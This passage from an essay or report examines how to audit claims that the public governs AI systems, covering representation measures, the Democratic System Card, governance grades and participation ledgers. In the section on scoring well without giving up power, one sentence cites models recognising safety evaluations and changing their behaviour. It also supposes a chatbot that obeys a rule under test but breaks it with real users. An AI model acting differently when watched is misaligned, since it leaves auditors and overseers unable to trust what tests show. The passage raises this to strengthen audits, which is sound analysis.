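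Individuals can lose out over time as well. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises school leavers on what to study. A university has no grounds for complaint if one answer leaves it out, since not every course suits every student. But if the chatbot never mentions the university to students who ask for exactly what it teaches, the pattern will show only in a record of many conversations.

### What researchers have measured so far

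Researchers have tested representation on real public consultations, but the measures of influence over AI exist mostly on paper.

| Measure | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|
| Scores for the five axioms | Only on paper for AI systems |
| Responsiveness to a reversed verdict | Only on paper for AI systems |
| Banzhaf index | Real voting bodies, such as the Council of the European Union |
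| Justified representation | Real online deliberations, including some of Meta's |
| The 1/k test for rankings | A simulation based on votes from LMArena |
| Temporal fairness | Only on paper for public input into AI |
| How well a summary covers people's responses | Canada's consultation on its AI strategy |

In the LMArena simulation, Haghtalab and colleagues modelled users whose tastes varied with the kind of question they asked. The standard ranking failed the test for the top four or five models when users within each category were fairly similar, while their own method's rankings passed for every list length. The simulation shows that the problem could arise on a real leaderboard, but not that real users are being excluded.

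De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited actual deliberations. At Stanford's deliberative polls, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator picks between 5 and 15 of them. The researchers examined 12 sessions, four of them from Meta's forums on AI. They gave each set of questions the score

α = c × k/n,

where n is the number of questions proposed, k is the number asked, and c is roughly the size of the largest group that would have been better served by a single question nobody asked. A score above 1 means that a group large enough to deserve its own question didn't get one.

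The moderators' choices scored above 1 in six of the 12 sessions. The worst score, an α of 2.23, came from a session of Meta's 2023 forum, where the moderator chose 11 of 293 proposed questions. A group of about 27 was large enough to merit a question, but one of about 60 got none. Random selection averaged 1.27 in that session, so the moderator did worse than chance. The forum's other session scored 0.83. Some of the researchers work at Meta, which makes the poor result for its forum more credible.

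A computer program that picked the best set of participants' own questions scored below 0.53 in every session. When an AI model wrote the questions instead, its average score was better than the moderator's in ten of the 12 sessions. De and colleagues have added the audit to a platform that organisers have used for deliberations in more than 50 countries, so a moderator can now check a set of questions before asking them.

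However, the scores depend on a guess about what people wanted. The researchers used a language model to judge how close each question was in wording and meaning to the one a participant had proposed, and assumed that she would value closer questions more. They couldn't go back and ask her. They also treated each proposed question as one voter, so participants who proposed nothing weren't counted.

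Other researchers have used data from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on some of each other's. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) reports an experiment with comments about campus protests. Requiring justified representation made the top comments much more representative without worsening the conversation on other measures, such as civility. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several ways of choosing opinions, on measures including the share of people who approve none of the chosen opinions. No method was best on every measure.

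Hafid and colleagues also explain why the basic axiom can be too weak. If a report has room for seven opinions and two very popular ones satisfy everyone's claim to representation, the organiser can fill the other five places however she likes. A stricter version, *balanced justified representation*, assigns every participant to one of the seven opinions, in groups of nearly equal size, so two popular opinions can't satisfy everyone's claim. But on Remesh each person votes on only a few opinions and a model predicts the rest of her votes, so an audit of this data partly measures how well the list represents predicted votes.

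*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines Canada's use of AI to summarise public responses about its national AI strategy. Canada received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people, and officials processed them with the help of language models. For two topics, education and trust, Mahajan used a language model to measure how close each person's response was to the nearest sentence in the topic's six-sentence official summary. The average closeness was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. Six responses drawn at random and used in place of the summary scored higher, averaging 0.57 and 0.58.

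That is a poor result for the summaries, though part of the gap may be due to style, since members of the public probably write more like each other than like civil servants. Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 17 per cent of participants on education and 15 per cent on trust. These figures mean less than they seem to, because Mahajan counts people as excluded if their closeness is more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 per cent of people are that far below average, however good the summary.

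Who was excluded is more informative. On trust, the summary excluded 88 per cent of a group of 193 people who distrusted technology companies and their oversight, and none of a group of 503 who wrote about building public trust in AI. The pattern isn't fully consistent, because the education summary covered one group of sceptics almost completely. The trust summary also has a sentence about strong scepticism and strict regulation, so it didn't omit distrust altogether. The measure may have missed a match that a human reader would see, or the sentence may be too general to convey what the 193 people wrote. Someone would have to compare it with their responses to find out.

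## What could an audit certify, and what would it miss?

Suppose the company tells the public that "our users decide how our AI talks about politics" and hires an auditor to confirm it. A responsiveness test would show whether the model follows the panel's rule, and a test for justified representation would show whether the panel's list of principles left out a large group. The auditor would still have to decide what other evidence to request and how to reach a verdict when the results conflict.

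### The Democratic System Card

Ovadya and colleagues designed the Democratic System Card, a questionnaire for this kind of assessment that covers thirteen dimensions in three groups. Six concern *process quality*: whether the participants represent the constituency, have the information they need, deliberate properly, reach decisions that someone can act on, can withstand manipulation, and leave a record that outsiders can understand and check. Three concern *delegation*: whether the company or government builds the process into its operations, can bind itself to the result, and has committed to doing so. The other four concern *trust*: whether the public knows about the process, is willing to take part, can rely on outside watchdogs, and accepts the process and its result as legitimate.

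Whoever fills in the card describes how the process works on each dimension and answers a set of guiding questions. The card ends with a written judgement, not a total score, of how much power the process can be trusted with. Ovadya and colleagues treat process quality separately from delegation because an outside organisation often runs the process, and that organisation can run an excellent assembly for a company that ignores the result.

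In their sample card for a hypothetical British assembly, the government promises to carry out the recommendations "to the maximum extent possible", but only those it accepts in principle. An auditor who recorded the promise without this condition would greatly overstate the assembly's power.

### A card for Anthropic's 2023 exercise

The table fills in a short card for Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the American public proposed principles for a chatbot.

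| Dimension | What happened | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1,002 roughly representative Americans took part, and nobody from other countries | Sampling records, including who declined |
| Informedness | Critics thought the organisers explained too little about language models | The instructions and background material that participants saw |
| Deliberation | Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's | Records of how long they spent and what they could discuss |
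| Substantiveness | Some statements would work as rules, but others were vague | The published remit, and the original statements beside the final wording |
| Robustness | Unclear | Checks for duplicate accounts and coordinated voting |
| Legibility | The researchers published their method and results | A log of proposals accepted and refused, with reasons |
| Integration | Anthropic trained a research model on the results and gave Claude one principle | Internal records of who chose that principle and why |
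| Ability to bind | Anthropic remained free to ignore the results | A contract, charter or law that a court would enforce |
| Commitment | Anthropic set no criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting principles | A dated promise from before the vote |
| Awareness | Unclear | A survey of Claude's users |
| Participation | Participants cast 38,252 votes | Response rates and records of payment |
| Accountability | No outside body could make Anthropic adopt the results | The written powers of any watchdog, and its reports |
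| Buy-in | Unclear | A survey that includes people who dislike the result |

The entries fit the L1 rating that Ovadya and colleagues gave the exercise. They also show how much an auditor would depend on documents that only the organisers hold. She would need the sampling records to tell whether the people who declined differed from those who took part, and the remit to tell which subjects the organisers had ruled out. The legal instrument is the only item she probably would not find, because Anthropic had not promised to adopt anything.

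*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes keeping the log as a Participation Ledger. Suppose a participant complains that a chatbot urged a grieving man to register to vote. The ledger gives the complaint a permanent identifier. When the company rewrites its rule, the entry for the change has to cite that identifier. Someone also turns the complaint into a test that the company can repeat on every later model. If a later model fails the test, the auditor can see that an old commitment has lapsed.

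Mushkani looked for such links in the documents of four urban AI projects, including one that produced images of more inclusive public spaces in Montreal. Three projects described the links partially and the fourth didn't describe them at all, so an auditor couldn't have traced them completely, even in projects built around participation. The ledger would help, but its entries record only what developers claim to have changed and why. A company could make a change for its own reasons and then cite a matching complaint as the cause. Mushkani also points out that the ledger is not a legal instrument, so a company could log all the advice it received and still be free to refuse it.

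### Grades from strong to failing

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, grades whole governance arrangements instead of single exercises. The rubric asks six questions:

- *Legitimacy*: does the arrangement justify its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept?
- *Accountability*: can an independent body find out what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
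- *Corrigibility*: can anyone outside correct or halt the AI system?
- *Non-domination*: can the people affected contest decisions effectively?
- *Subsidiarity*: does each decision rest with the lowest level of authority that can handle it?
- *Resilience*: would the arrangement keep working if part of it failed?

Each answer gets one of four grades, defined by written indicators. An arrangement is "failing" on legitimacy, for example, if private actors exercise something close to governmental authority without democratic authorisation. Rost applied the questions to five ways of governing AI and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which people often propose as a model for governing AI.

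| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| IAEA nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
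| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI laboratories' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Rost explains one grade in full, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) "strong" on accountability. The agency earns it because it publishes summaries of its decisions, answers to Congress and can recall a device. But it relies heavily on manufacturers' reports once a device is on the market, so Rost accepts that another analyst might choose "adequate". The laboratories do worst because they write their own safety commitments, judge whether they have kept them and can revise them alone.

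That result is convincing, but some of the finer distinctions are less so. Rost devised the framework and was the only person to apply it. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The laboratories get the better grade of "strained" because they can correct their own models. But Rost's question is about outside correction, so "failing" seems right for both, and Rost concedes that a reviewer could argue this. The EU AI Act also gets the same six grades as American sentencing software, although an elected parliament passed the Act and no comparable law governs the software. The grades are therefore most useful when read with the evidence for them, as Rost intends.

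### Why an average misleads

Neither instrument adds up its results, but a company that wants a certificate may prefer a single number. Suppose its auditor scores the company's process out of 10 on each of the card's thirteen dimensions. The process gets 9 on twelve of them and 0 on ability to bind, because the board can overrule the panel at any time. The average is about 8.3, even though the process transfers no secure power.

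Giving more weight to ability to bind doesn't solve the problem. Neither does a geometric mean, which multiplies the thirteen scores and takes the thirteenth root. The table compares both methods with requiring a score of at least 5 on every dimension.

| Ability to bind | Each of the other twelve | Average | Average with binding counted as half | Geometric mean | Meets the minimum of 5 throughout |
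|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 9 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Yes |

If binding counts for half the score, a process that binds the company to an ignorant and unrepresentative panel scores 5.0. The geometric mean is zero if any component is zero, but it rises to 7.6 if the company makes a token concession worth one point. Only the minimum threshold rejects all three lopsided processes.

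Rost's grades show the same effect in a real case. If "failing" counts as 0 and "strong" as 3, the UK institute's grades average about 1.2, slightly better than "strained", although the institute can't block a release. Rost treats each dimension as a necessary condition, so good grades elsewhere don't cancel a failure.

Minimum thresholds have drawbacks too. A process that scores 4.9 on one dimension fails while one that scores 5.0 passes, although the auditor's judgement is unlikely to be that precise. A company that improves twelve dimensions from 2 to 9 gets no credit if the thirteenth stays at 2. The right threshold also depends on what the company says about its process. A company that says only that it consulted users doesn't need a binding process, but one that says users decide needs a high score on ability to bind. It also needs a high score on informedness because, as Ovadya and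 colleagues warn, a binding process can commit a company to a badly made decision. The auditor should therefore publish all thirteen results and say which thresholds the company's claim requires.

### What a survey of trust measures

A high buy-in score measures only perceived legitimacy, and that perception can be mistaken. One reason is what Stone and Mittelstadt call embeddedness. The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the more reluctant people are to re-examine it. Approval of the company's panel could rise every year just because people have got used to the chatbot.

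Abiri would give surveys a bigger role, because he uses "legitimacy" to mean public recognition that power is rightful and wants regulators to pursue that recognition as a goal in itself. But he also says that good procedures inside a company cannot supply the public authorisation it lacks. On his view, a survey could show that a panel had won public recognition, but not that the company was morally entitled to rely on it.

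Surveys can still put useful pressure on a company. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of campaigns against Nike's and Apple's use of sweatshop labour, where public disapproval could push the companies to change. An auditor could also make a survey more informative by telling a random half of the respondents that the board can overrule the panel. If 80 per cent of the uninformed half approve of the process but only 45 per cent of the informed half do, much of the approval rests on a misunderstanding.

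### Scoring well without giving up power

Organisations have reasons to look democratic while giving up as little control as they can. In their guide to choosing a democracy level, Ovadya and colleagues ask whether a public process offers an opportunity for "decreased criticism or consequences". That prospect may persuade executives to share power, but it also rewards them for getting a good score while conceding little.

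The easiest way to audit public input is to count activities. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families when someone calls a county hotline about possible child abuse or neglect. An official document called community engagement "a priority" and mentioned six meetings about the project, so an audit that counted only meetings would have rated the county well. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, compared the document with the county's process evaluation and found that the outside participants were people such as service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. They found no sign that the families themselves took part.

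Pandey and Saxena call the general problem the *legibility trap*. Institutions record the kinds of input that fit their forms, such as a worry about data security, and filter out the kinds that would constrain them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all. More detailed logs will have the same problem, because officials chose the categories before anyone spoke. Pandey and Saxena base this on their own reading of 22 documents from three American cases, and they give no figures for how often they agreed. Their main source for a council debate in Detroit is a radio station's report, which is weak evidence of what the official record omitted. The Allegheny comparison is stronger because it compares two official documents.

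An auditor can partly correct for the trap by requiring the log to include demands that fell outside the remit. She should also report which decisions the panel controls, because a panel with a binding vote only on trivial wording would otherwise get full marks for ability to bind.

The model can defeat an audit as well. Rost cites research in which leading models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. A chatbot could follow the panel's rule on politics during the auditor's tests and break it with real users. The auditor would therefore need to examine a sample of real conversations, while protecting users' privacy.

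### What AI audits ask about now

Current rules and proposals mostly cover safety, security and individual rights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor following this plan could establish that a chatbot's safeguards work as the company says, but would not have to ask who gave the company the right to choose them. If a company wrote its panel's powers into its safety policy, the audit might also cover those powers, because the paper proposes that auditors check whether companies follow their own policies.

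The law has similar gaps. According to Rost, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance with the EU AI Act, and the scope of the Act's right to an explanation is unclear. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents but gives the state no authority over the models' release. Neither law requires a company to show that the people affected authorised its rules. In a 2024 memorandum, Abiri notes, the White House told federal agencies to consult the public about AI that affects people's rights. But consultation leaves the agency free to decide, and the next administration replaced the memorandum in 2025. Some of the many other national rules and technical standards may go further.

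Pandey and Saxena describe an ordinance in Oakland, California, that lets the city council approve surveillance technology only after it has considered a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission and decided that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. An auditor can check whether the council did this before the police acquired the technology. The commission only advises, but the police cannot remove it from the process, and elected councillors have to approve the purchase. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a power of refusal established in law beforehand, a watchdog independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and a yearly review.

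### Who authorises the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The government would approve the new body's standards, so its authority would come from outside the industry.

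Government approval doesn't settle which measures to use. A panel of customers can meet the representation requirement if the standard defines the constituency as the company's users. The same panel fails if the standard includes everyone the model affects, because it excludes the refugee whose future depends on how those users vote. Rost describes a similar problem in the EU, where private standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications without the democratic authorisation that the Act itself had. Even the council that Bachmann and colleagues suggest for weighting each group's input would need its own auditor.

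A legislature could reduce this problem by authorising the auditor to inspect records and publish her findings, but not to decide who should have had a vote. She could then report that a panel represents the company's American users well and everyone else badly, and leave the public to debate whether that is enough.

She would also need staff and the power to obtain documents. Oakland's commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission requested. Outside government, participants rarely have even a formal right to obtain documents. *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds that participatory AI projects seldom give people rights to contest or audit a system after its release.

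### Catching false claims

These limits weaken a certificate of legitimacy more than they weaken an audit that looks for false claims. An auditor certifying that the company's panel has rightful authority would have to settle who belongs in the constituency and whether a lottery can authorise anyone, which philosophers haven't settled. She could show that users do not decide how the AI talks about politics just by citing the clause that lets the board overrule them, or by testing the model and finding that it behaves the same way whatever the panel chooses.

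Ovadya and colleagues hope their framework will, among other things, reveal when organisations claim to be more democratic than they are. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, similarly distinguishes claims of participation from influence on decisions when selecting which projects to include.

A company could respond to a critical audit by making a more modest claim, such as "we ask our users how our AI should talk about politics". This would give users no more power, but journalists and legislators could no longer mistake its user panel for a reason to leave the matter to the company.
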